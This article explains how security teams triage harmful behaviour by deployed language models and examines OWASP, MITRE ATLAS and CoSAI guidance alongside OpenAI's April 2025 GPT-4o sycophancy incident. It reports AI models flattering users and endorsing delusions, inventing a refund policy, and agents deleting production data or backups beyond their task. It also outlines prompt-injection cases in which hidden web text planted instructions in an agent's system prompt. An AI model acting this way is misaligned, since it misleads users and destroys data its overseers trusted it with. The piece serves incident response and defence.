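# How security operations teams should triage behavioral incidents from deployed language models

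## What a security operations team does, and what a behavioral incident is

A large language model is a program that produces text, code or commands in response to written input. Companies run these models inside customer service desks, search tools and office software. Many models now work as agents, which can use tools to, for example, run code, send email or change a database. A behavioral incident occurs when a deployed model does harm although nobody has attacked it. For example, the model may begin to agree with whatever users tell it, promise a refund the company does not offer, or delete records it had permission to modify.

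The first alert often goes to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for signs of trouble, sorts the alerts and starts the response. In the sorting step, called triage, the team makes the first decisions about whether an alert is real, what kind of event it is, how serious it is, who owns it and what must stop now. SOC teams have long practice at triaging attacks. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) write in *When the Playbook Breaks* that most security organizations have mature playbooks for ransomware, email fraud and stolen cloud accounts, but very few have one for any incident specific to AI. Their example of an incident without a playbook still involves an intruder, who has been manipulating a company's assistant for three weeks. A model that misbehaves unprovoked is even less like the incidents most SOCs have rehearsed.

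### From log to playbook

SOC work starts with logs, the records that servers, laptops, firewalls and login systems keep of what they do. The SOC gathers these in a central system called a SIEM (security information and event management). *To SOC or not to SOC* (2023), by David S, a senior security architect at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how the SIEM correlates the logs, checks them against rules and sends out alerts for analysts to triage. The SOC is often separate from the team that runs the service, and is sometimes an outside contractor. David S warns that outside analysts may not know how a project is built, which matters a good deal when the project contains a language model.

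Larger SOCs work in tiers. Tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensic work, according to the research survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). For familiar problems, analysts follow a playbook, a written sequence of steps. A playbook for a stolen password might have the analyst lock the account, end its open sessions and list what the intruder accessed. Serious events go to incident responders, who collect evidence, limit the damage and bring in the managers with authority to shut a service down.

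Alert volume shapes how analysts work. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Under that load, analysts suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity and rely on the score the tool assigns. These habits are understandable, but a tool built to spot intruders is unlikely to give a behavioral incident a high score. Ndichu and colleagues also define the screening task formally with only two true labels for an alert, malicious or benign. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice with no attacker involved is not malicious, so an analyst with only those two labels will close the ticket as benign.

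*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the standard American reference for what happens around and after triage. Published in April 2025, it is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the ongoing preparation of setting policy and roles, knowing the risks, and keeping safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Lessons from any function feed back into all of them at any time. The 2012 revision described a cycle of four phases with the lessons at the end, which suited a period when most incidents were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

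Triage is mainly part of Respond. Nelson and colleagues say the team should check that a reported incident is real, estimate its severity and urgency, and then sort it by type, such as data breach, ransomware, account takeover or denial of service.

Nelson and colleagues' definitions are broader than their examples. They define an adverse event as any event with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, which includes every behavioral incident. The definition of a cybersecurity incident is narrower and covers only events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that breach law, security policy or acceptable use policy. An agent that wipes a database plainly affects integrity and availability. A chatbot that flatters its users affects neither, and would count only if the organization had a policy covering it. All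 seven sample incidents begin with an attacker, but Nelson and colleagues also caution that anomalies "may have benign or malicious foundations", and they recommend watching outside service providers for departures from expected behavior. A SOC could cite this NIST guidance as a basis for monitoring a rented model.

### The layers of a deployed model

What people call "the model" is in practice a set of parts, several of which can change without anyone in the SOC knowing. Suppose a customer types a question into a company's assistant. The company's application adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), documents it has looked up, notes from earlier sessions, and a list of tools the model may use. It then sends all of this to the vendor under a model name. The vendor's software matches that name to a particular version of the model, may screen the input,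 and runs the model on the serving stack, which is the hardware and software that run a model and return its answers. Filters may check the answer on its way back. If the answer contains a request to use a tool, the application carries out the request with whatever permissions the application has.

The table shows who can change each layer when an organization rents the model. An organization that runs a model on its own machines controls nearly all the layers.

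| Layer | Its effect on behavior | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Sets the underlying tendencies, through the trained weights | Vendor; the customer chooses the name and sometimes the update policy |
| System prompt | Sets role, tone, rules and limits | Customer; the vendor, in a ready-made chat product |
| Retrieved documents | Supply facts, and sometimes stray instructions | Customer, and anyone who can edit the documents |
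| Memory | Carries earlier conversations into new ones | Customer or vendor, and users through what they type |
| Tools and permissions | Decide what an answer can do in the world | Customer; outside suppliers of tools |
| Filters | Block or alter inputs and answers | Vendor and customer, each with its own |
| Serving stack | Turns the model's calculations into text | Vendor or cloud host |

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides responsibility in much the same way. It assigns the model's robustness, its safety training and the serving infrastructure to providers, and leaves prompts, application filters and the detection of incidents to customers. Customers are therefore responsible for detecting incidents even though they have the poorest view of the provider's layers.

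Model names cause particular trouble because some are aliases, which the vendor can point at a new snapshot (a fixed version of the model). Google Cloud offers aliases that always lead to the latest stable release of a Gemini model. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to the snapshot behind chat-latest on June 24 and August 6, 2026, and recommends a different model for production use. A company that had built on chat-latest anyway would have been running a different model on August 7 than on August 5, with no change in its own code.

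Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud service choose an update policy for standard deployments. A deployment can move to each new default version, move only when its current version retires, or never move, in which case it stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft advises customers to keep an inventory of the model, version, update policy and owner for each application. An analyst investigating an unexplained change in a model's behavior would want that inventory within minutes.

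A model's name is an even weaker guide to behavior when a router chooses a model for each request from a pool. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Microsoft automatically refreshes the pool behind its model router while the customer's endpoint stays the same. Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted in the article, says a new model in the pool can change refusals, the choice of tools and patterns of failure, even if the API (the interface through which one program calls another) is stable.

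Pinning a snapshot removes much, but not all, of this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the 4.6 generation each model name has referred to one fixed snapshot, and updated versions get new names. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, and occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. Anthropic calls an infrastructure update the most likely cause when a previously stable model name starts to behave differently, but this is sound advice only after the customer has ruled out its own prompt, documents and tools. OpenAI has made similar changes. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster without changing its weights, and in March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 reads images, keeping the same model name and telling customers they didn't need to do anything.

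Vendors also change model behavior on purpose. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave. Among other changes, the revision clarified how assistants should handle false premises in a question. Publishing a revision does not alter a running model, but if a later version corrects users more often as a result, some customers will report the change as a fault even though the vendor considers it an improvement.

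### Behavioral incident, value drift and exploit

A behavioral incident is a harmful or out-of-policy output or action by a model in use that no attacker caused. Value drift is a lasting change in what a model favors, permits or refuses, such as agreeing with users more often after an update. "Value" here refers only to a pattern in the outputs, whether or not the model has an inner life. A single bad answer can be a behavioral incident without any drift, because models routinely produce some bad answers. Drift can also cause thousands of incidents, each too minor to warrant a ticket.

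Value drift also differs from what engineers usually mean by "model drift", a term CoSAI uses for a decline in accuracy or calibration as the incoming data changes. A model could start praising bad business plans while keeping its score on every accuracy test, so a dashboard that tracks accuracy may not show the change.

In an exploit, someone deliberately uses a weakness. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where the model will read them, such as in an email or on a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its proper instructions. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training material or with documents that the application retrieves. An attacker with stolen credentials uses a valid password or key and appears in the logs as a legitimate user.

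Analysts can't see this distinction in the alert queue, though it is clear on paper. Suppose a customer complains that a shop's assistant promised a full refund against company policy. The promise reads the same whatever caused it. The customer may have tricked the assistant, somebody may have planted a false policy in the document store, or a colleague may have reworded the system prompt the evening before. The vendor may have moved a model alias to a new snapshot, or the assistant may always have given that answer one time in a hundred.

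An analyst can rule out an attacker only after examining the input, the retrieved documents, the account and the recent changes, so triage cannot start by assuming whether there was an attack. A SOC that wrongly assumes an attack may block an innocent customer and search for an intruder who does not exist while the assistant keeps promising refunds to everyone else. If it wrongly assumes a quirk of the model and passes the ticket to the product team, the attacker keeps their access. The early steps must therefore make sense under either explanation, such as saving the transcript (the stored record of the session's inputs, outputs and tool actions) and stopping any harm still in progress.

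### Where familiar habits fail

Microsoft's *Incident response for AI* (April 2026) describes the usual routine, in which responders trace the code path, find the defect, patch it, and show that the same input no longer produces the bad result. This routine relies on reproducing the fault, which is harder with language models because their output is partly random. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the serving software commonly picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next.

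A quick retest can be misleading. If a prompt yields a harmful answer in 5% of runs, an analyst who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of seeing nothing wrong. The analyst would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once. Failing to reproduce the answer is therefore weak grounds for closing a ticket. Meghnagi and colleagues advise investigators to reconstruct events from interaction logs instead of running the prompt again, which is possible only if someone kept the logs.

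Behavioral failures can also look like normal traffic in network logs. When an attacker talks a chatbot into revealing another user's data, Meghnagi and colleagues observe, the network records one more API call with response code 200, which means success. A flattering or false answer that nobody tried to elicit gets the same code. Microsoft lists more useful signals, such as odd patterns in outputs, a jump in user reports, shifts in content filter scores, and unexpected behavior after an update. Many organizations do not yet collect these signals and may first learn of an incident from customers or social media. A complaint relayed by the help desk may therefore be the best evidence available, and the SOC should treat it as an alert. Microsoft also notes that the privacy defaults of AI systems, such as minimal logging and short retention, reduce the records available to investigators. An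 organization has to decide how to balance privacy and investigation before an incident, since it cannot recover a conversation that it never stored.

Behavioral incidents are also hard to classify. Security teams sort harm by confidentiality, integrity and availability, but dangerous instructions or abuse aimed at a particular group may affect none of these. Microsoft warns that a team without categories for such harms will file them under "other" and lose useful information about them. Existing severity scores also fit poorly, because the same error matters far more in medical advice than in a trivia game, and network traffic alone doesn't show where the error occurred.

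The search for a root cause also differs. A conventional investigation ends with a defect that somebody can fix. In an AI incident, according to Microsoft, training data, later fine-tuning, the user's context and retrieved documents can combine to produce the behavior, and investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single one. Microsoft advises teams to proceed despite that ambiguity. It prefers to repair in stages and keep monitoring under varied conditions afterwards, because one clean test is weak evidence that the repair worked.

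Microsoft's account draws on its own response work, offers no case data, and is written largely with abusive users in mind. But most of its points follow from how the systems work and don't depend on anyone's motive. Microsoft also says much of traditional incident response still applies. One person should be in command, containment (stopping the harm before anyone knows the cause) should come before investigation, and no one should be penalized for raising a false alarm. Containment has some urgency because models respond so quickly. According to Microsoft, a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

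## What the published security guidance says when there is no attacker

An analyst without a playbook for a misbehaving model will probably look for one in the published security guidance. The main documents are MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of the techniques attackers use against AI systems; two ranked lists of risks and an incident response guide from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance); and the CoSAI framework. OWASP and CoSAI both acknowledge that a model can do harm by itself. Much of the advice on preventing and containing such harm is usable, but the guidance offers much less help with classifying it, rating its severity or working out whether an attacker was involved.

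### A catalog of attackers' methods

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, organizes ATLAS by attackers' goals. It calls each goal a tactic, such as getting into a system or stealing credentials, and each way of reaching it a technique, such as prompt injection. Mitigations are the defenses MITRE recommends against a technique. Case studies list, in order, the techniques used in an attack, either real or staged by researchers.

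The catalog has grown considerably because of agents. In February, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects to messaging apps and can run commands on its user's machine. MITRE examined four cases from January 25 to February 3 and identified seven new techniques. In one case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet, read the credentials in a configuration file, and used the chat window to take full control of the container (an isolated software environment) running the agent. In another, researchers hid a malicious prompt in an add-on that reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

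The fourth case shows that ATLAS is good at helping analysts trace an attack. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page with hidden text that imitated OpenClaw's own control markers. When the agent read the page, it ran a script that planted instructions in its future system prompts. The attacker could then send new commands from a remote server. An analyst who finds an unexplained line in a system prompt can use this sequence to look for the page that started the attack and the server that sends the commands. MITRE also lists defenses, such as stopping the agent from calling tools based on untrusted data, though it marks the defenses against three of the techniques as still under investigation.

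All four cases involve an attacker or a researcher acting as one. Suppose a vendor's update makes an assistant agree with its users more often. Nobody is trying to gain access, steal credentials or avoid detection, so the analyst would have to invent an intention before choosing a tactic. The nearest match in the OpenClaw report is MITRE's observation that the agent relies on an outside model without checking its fine-tuning data or safety alignment. MITRE files this under supply chain compromise and recommends controlling access to stored models and data. Access controls can stop an intruder from tampering with a model, but they don't help when the vendor itself releases a more flattering one.

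Trend Micro, a security company, says that accidental risk often stems from a weakness rather than an ATLAS technique or an OWASP vulnerability. It discusses a classification that records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the cause was accidental or intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. An analyst can enter "unknown" for who caused the harm, which is usually the accurate answer in the first hour, whereas choosing an ATLAS technique implies that someone acted deliberately.

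### What experts fear and what the record contains

OWASP's best-known AI document, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers a wider range of failures. OWASP released the latest edition on August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The table lists the risks in ranked order, with an example of how each might arise without an attacker.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | How it might arise without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
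| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A customer's innocent wording changes the model's behavior |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Users type in private data that later appears in an answer |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | A confused agent uses permissions it never needed |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A supplier ships a faulty model or component |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Hard to imagine, since poisoning implies tampering |
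| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | An agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up costs |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The model states something false with confidence |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | The model repeats its instructions to an ordinary user |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in document search) | 8 | Poor separation lets one customer's documents reach another |
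| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | An application runs faulty output without checking it |

Even the term "prompt injection" can cover incidents with no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes it as input from a legitimate or malicious user that alters the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. Under this definition, an analyst could correctly label an innocent customer's odd phrasing as prompt injection, but colleagues who read the ticket would start looking for an attacker.

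Earlier editions of the ranking relied on practitioners' judgment alone. For 2026, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project leaders also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. They built classifiers to sort the records, and 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data should be able to move an entry by a tier, but should not overturn the judgment of hundreds of people.

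Prompt injection ranked much higher in the vote than in the incident data, and it would not make the top 10 on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, which is the widest gap on the list according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the application security company Invicti.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect," meaning that security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because a rare attack and a common attack that defenders usually stop would both produce few public records. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, gives a better argument for keeping prompt injection first. Soroko points out that instructions and data reach the model through the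 same channel, so every defense lowers the probability of a successful attack without bringing it to zero.

Model errors account for more of the known problems than practitioners expected, so a SOC that sets its priorities by what practitioners fear will be least prepared for them. Some of these errors will even look like security alerts. In an example from Invicti, a developer's AI assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an on-call engineer investigates it for three hours.

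The data are much weaker evidence about value drift. Vulnerability databases collect software flaws, and harm databases contain only events that somebody noticed. An assistant that became slightly more flattering last month would probably appear in neither. OWASP's misinformation category fits flattery only loosely. It covers output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading but credible enough to influence a decision, while flattery need not include a false statement.

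### Agents with too much freedom

OWASP uses "excessive agency" to mean giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. The risk climbed from sixth place to third, and the vote and the incident data agree on it. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry in OWASP's previous edition, applies the definition "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The triggers it lists include a clumsy but harmless prompt, a poorly performing model and prompt injection. This is probably the most useful entry on the list for an analyst who does not yet know the cause of an incident.

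OWASP's remedies also apply whatever the cause. It advises teams to give agents fewer tools, narrower functions within each tool and fewer permissions. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. An agent that can reach only one customer record can't delete the whole database, whether an attacker fooled it or it misread a request. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, takes the same view in a September announcement from OWASP (2026), which recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can do.

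However, permissions only limit actions. A customer service assistant with no tools can still flatter people, lie to them or promise them refunds. A team that followed OWASP's advice perfectly would limit what its agent could do, but would have no protection against a change in the agent's manner or honesty.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects more broadly to the emphasis on control. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that nobody can inspect and approve an agent's behavior in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run. Maccherone would put the effort into sensing failures quickly, finding their cause and letting the system adapt, and also claims that the cure for excessive agency is more agency, directed at the right thing. It would be hard to persuade people of that claim after an agent has deleted a production database. But the case for better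 sensing is strong for harmful speech, which permissions do nothing to prevent.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers a model that is one component of an application. A separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers a model that acts through tools and carries memory between sessions. The last entry on the agentic list is rogue agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe as showing "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is Replit's coding agent, which accidentally destroyed a customer's data with no attacker involved.

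Security vendors' accounts of OWASP's ASI10 entry are less clear about whether an attacker must be involved. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training page, defines them as malicious or compromised agents that deviate from their intended function. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes agents that keep misbehaving after a team has removed the malicious source, but also an agent told to minimize costs that deletes the production backups because that saves the most money. Nobody needs to have compromised the cost-cutting agent, so an analyst who took "malicious or compromised" literally would either exclude it from the category or waste time searching for an intruder.

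Snyk also observes that each action may look reasonable on its own even when the overall pattern is dangerous, so a control that checks one action at a time will miss the danger. This holds for both kinds of agent. Analysts should therefore read the whole session before closing a ticket about a single odd command.

### Attack or malfunction

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is the closest of these documents to what a SOC analyst needs. Security practitioners wrote it for their peers, assuming no deep knowledge of generative AI. They found no widely accepted definition of an AI incident and settled on one broad enough to include every behavioral incident. It covers any event in which an AI system's behavior or misbehavior leads to unintended, harmful or risk-elevating outcomes.

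The first example in OWASP's guide involves no attacker. Air Canada's customer service chatbot misled a passenger by inventing a policy on bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. OWASP explains that the randomness of generated output can cause harm "without any attacker present". It also advises organizations to plan for incidents in which the AI system is itself the source of false or harmful actions, and to consider having an AI specialist on call.

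OWASP's diagnostic section divides an AI system into four layers: the model, the implementation (the code and pipelines around the model), the system (storage and computing infrastructure) and the runtime (live inputs and outputs). For each layer, it lists signs of "AI compromise" and signs of "cyber compromise", but it has no separate list for ordinary malfunctions. It lists a shift in behavior after retraining on new data as a sign of data poisoning, and harmful output beyond the system's intended scope as a sign of compromise at runtime.

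Both signs have innocent explanations. An analyst who followed the lists literally after a vendor's deliberate update would open a poisoning investigation. The signs are still worth checking, since poisoning can look exactly the same. But the analyst has no corresponding list of evidence for a malfunction, such as a vendor's release note from the same day or identical complaints from unrelated customers.

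The guide's three chapters on responding to specific events cover attacks on AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers. Its definition includes cases like Air Canada's, but it has no chapter on how analysts should handle them.

CoSAI's definitions also don't match its triage procedure, partly because it has two lists of incident types. The list in the executive summary includes model drift and unexpected or harmful outputs. A longer list later on includes harmless prompts that trigger harmful output and "Rogue Agentic AI", meaning agents that take unexpected actions, but not model drift. CoSAI's example of a rogue agent is one that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks". At triage, CoSAI tells analysts to confirm that they have a security incident and then to classify it by "AI attack categories" from the longer list. An analyst with a drifting model could get stuck at both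 steps.

CoSAI also tells organizations to maintain playbooks for bias and drift, but does not supply one. Its six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two ways of planting false memories or documents in an agent, poisoned document retrieval, and the theft of cloud credentials. Its five case studies are also about attacks. An organization that copied the samples would be well prepared for memory injection, which researchers have mostly demonstrated in experiments, but would have no playbook for the failure that put Air Canada before a tribunal.

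### Rating a slight change that affects everyone

OWASP's guide includes a severity matrix. Responders score an incident from 1 to 4 on several dimensions, and the highest score sets the severity. This rule works well for a breach, where a single disastrous consequence should be enough to justify an urgent response. Averaging the scores would understate the severity.

This rule works less well for value drift because it doesn't add scores together. An incident that rates 2 on every dimension gets the same severity as one that rates 2 on a single dimension and 1 on the rest. Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations a week, and an update makes it endorse users' mistaken beliefs in an extra 2% of them. That makes 20,000 more bad answers a week, most of them trivial individually.

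OWASP advises organizations to consider financial, operational, reputational and legal consequences when they assess risk. When the first alert about this assistant arrives, the company may have lost no money, had no outage, attracted no press coverage and broken no law. In that case, each consequence would score 1, so the highest score would also be 1. The rating would rise sharply once a newspaper reported the problem or a user acted on bad medical advice, but by then the assistant would have given several weeks of answers.

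A dimension for the number of people affected would help, provided that the analyst estimates how many conversations went wrong instead of just counting complaints. CoSAI's summary handles this better, with triage based on severity, blast radius (how far the incident reaches), regulatory exposure and customer impact, so a small harm that reaches every user can affect the rating. OWASP's advice on risk registers usefully includes how fast a risk could materialize, as well as how likely and how severe it is. A SOC could also consider speed in live incidents, since a fault that produces 20,000 bad answers a week deserves a faster response than one that produces 20.

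### Containment, and who owns the fix

The CoSAI framework's most useful advice for behavioral incidents is on containment. Teams can disable an agent's tools, return to an earlier model, tighten content filters or have a human review the output. They can also reset the system's memory, if it has one, and quarantine the source of any documents it retrieves. These measures work whether or not there was an attack, but blocking a user or an IP address, which CoSAI also lists, makes sense only if there was one. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before taking any of these steps, which is important because resetting an agent's memory may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

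One measure CoSAI recommends for a basic language model, lowering the temperature, could backfire. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and lowering it makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones rarer. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, halving the temperature squares each answer's probability and then rescales the results to sum to one. A harmful answer that appeared 5% of the time would fall to about 0.3%. But if an update has made flattery the model's usual response, at 60%, the same change would raise it to about 69%. Lowering the temperature therefore suits an occasional bad answer but is the wrong response when the model's usual response has changed.

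The checks that CoSAI recommends after a repair also need adapting. They include penetration tests, attempts to reproduce the attack, and red-team exercises in which staff play the attacker. Value drift involves no attack to reproduce, so the team would instead have to compare the model's answers before and after the repair.

CoSAI divides ownership between providers, which are base model developers, agent developers and companies that host models, and consumers, which are application developers and the organizations that use the applications. Providers should also build in standardized guardrails, and consumers should also monitor compliance. CoSAI's description of this split does not mention any duty for providers to tell customers when a model's behavior has changed, so customers would have to secure such notice by contract or find the change themselves.

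In CoSAI's sample table of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, and the legal team is consulted. This arrangement is easiest to follow when the organization runs its own model. An organization that uses a vendor's model can always switch off its own application, but it can return to an earlier version of the model only while the vendor still offers it.

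OWASP's sample risk register is a precedent for incidents that the SOC should begin handling but not own. It assigns prompt injection to the chief information security officer or chief AI officer, and biased output to the chief risk officer or the legal team, with output audits among the controls. OWASP recommends naming owners so that security and business teams don't each leave AI risks to the other. Value drift seems closer to biased output than to prompt injection, and an organization could quickly add a line for it to the register.

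### Why security bodies write about adversaries

Security bodies have good reasons to focus on attackers. Attackers reuse methods that work, so describing an attack on one company helps protect the next. Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team was looking for "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Blocking one of those can stop many different attacks. Unlike a faulty model, attackers also adapt to what the defender does, and security teams have the skills to deal with this, which product teams usually lack.

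CoSAI and OWASP are open about the scope of their guidance. CoSAI presents its framework as a way to minimize the impact of exploitation, and OWASP calls its guide a complement to existing processes. A narrow scope also keeps the SOC's workload down. If every false statement by a chatbot became a security incident, analysts who already sort through thousands of harmless alerts would have thousands more, many about tone or wording that a product manager could judge better.

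But the argument from reuse also applies to some behavioral incidents. When a vendor changes a model that thousands of companies rent, they may all encounter the same fault in the same week. A good description of the fault from one company would then help the others as much as any account of an attack. MITRE already runs a scheme for sharing AI incidents.

Leaving malfunctions to the product team also works only if the SOC can recognize a malfunction. The SOC gets the alert first, often when nobody on the product team is awake, and the analyst should not hand it over until an attack looks unlikely. The published guidance gives the analyst dozens of signs of compromise to check for, but very few signs of an ordinary fault.

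## A vendor update that changed a model's values: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter its users. No attacker was involved. A week later OpenAI published a postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), with enough detail to follow the incident day by day. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

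OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff spent the next two days monitoring early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Some users had the flattering model for more than three days before the prompt change, and the last of them did not get the old version back until Tuesday.

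Users had noticed too, and the technology news site VentureBeat (2025) collected examples they posted on Reddit and X. ChatGPT said a joke business idea was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. It praised the clarity and self-trust of a user pretending to have paranoid delusions. Another user received what they called an "open endorsement" of terrorism-related ideas.

A SOC that received these three complaints separately would probably have sent them to different places. The terrorism example looks like a jailbreak, in which someone talks the model out of its safety rules. The delusions came from a user who was testing the model, and the business idea was a joke. Analysts could have closed each ticket without connecting it to the others. The link between them was the date the behavior began, which analysts should record for every complaint about a model.

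### How several improvements added up to flattery

OpenAI trains each update by fine-tuning a base model on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure different qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

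The April update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

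A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer leads by 0.2 − 0.6*w*. A change that sets *w* to 0.15 leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.11, so it passes. But three changes of that size bring *w* to 0.45, and the flattering answer leads by 0.07. Training would then push the model toward flattery, although none of the three changes would have done so alone.

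The real update was messier because some of its changes did not involve reward signals, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also saw cases in which a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. A week after the update, OpenAI could still only say which changes might have contributed. A customer's analysts can't expect to do better, and they shouldn't delay containment to look for the cause. OpenAI itself restored the previous version before it understood what was wrong with the update.

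### Why the checks passed it

OpenAI had reviewed the update in four ways. Offline evaluations measured the model's performance on fixed sets of questions, including some about personality. Expert testers talked to it in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations tested for dangerous behavior. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users with the old one.

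OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, which is also the emphasis of the published security guidance. OpenAI had been extending its tests to hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a release. It had no deployment test for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was yet part of the launch process.

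The A/B test had a subtler weakness. OpenAI uses these tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, users' preferences between answers, and usage patterns. It had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then treated their approval as evidence that the training had gone well, so a model that pleased users too much would easily pass the test.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) judges that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Willison also likens OpenAI's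 account to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

Willison's criticism is fair, though it benefits from hindsight. Testers may well have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often their doubts prove right. A rule that any tester's hunch stops a launch might stop nearly all launches. But OpenAI could have held the update for a few days, asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, and written a test for whatever those conversations had in common. This would have taken little effort compared with a public rollback.

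### Weighing a vague complaint against a healthy dashboard

An analyst at a company that uses the model may face the same choice on a smaller scale. Someone in sales writes that the assistant "has gone weird" since the weekend, while the dashboard shows normal uptime, speed and accuracy. SOC staff usually have good reason to trust metrics over anecdotes, but here they need to ask whether any of those metrics would change if the complaint were true.

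Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an update has made the assistant sycophantic. Uptime and speed would be normal either way, so normal readings leave the chance at 20%. But if a test for sycophancy detects the problem 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, a clean result cuts the chance to about 5%. Until someone runs such a test, the complaint is the analyst's only relevant evidence, however vague it is.

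One complaint is still weak evidence and doesn't justify escalating to the head of engineering. The analyst should ask for the transcript, find out what the person expected, and look for similar reports from unrelated users. If several of them describe the same change and date it to the same few days, the analyst has grounds to escalate, even if none of the users can say exactly what is wrong.

Some metrics may even improve when a model's behavior gets worse. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the new model, so a company that tracks satisfaction with its assistant might have seen an improvement that weekend. A sudden rise in approval that the company did nothing to cause deserves the same scrutiny as a sudden fall.

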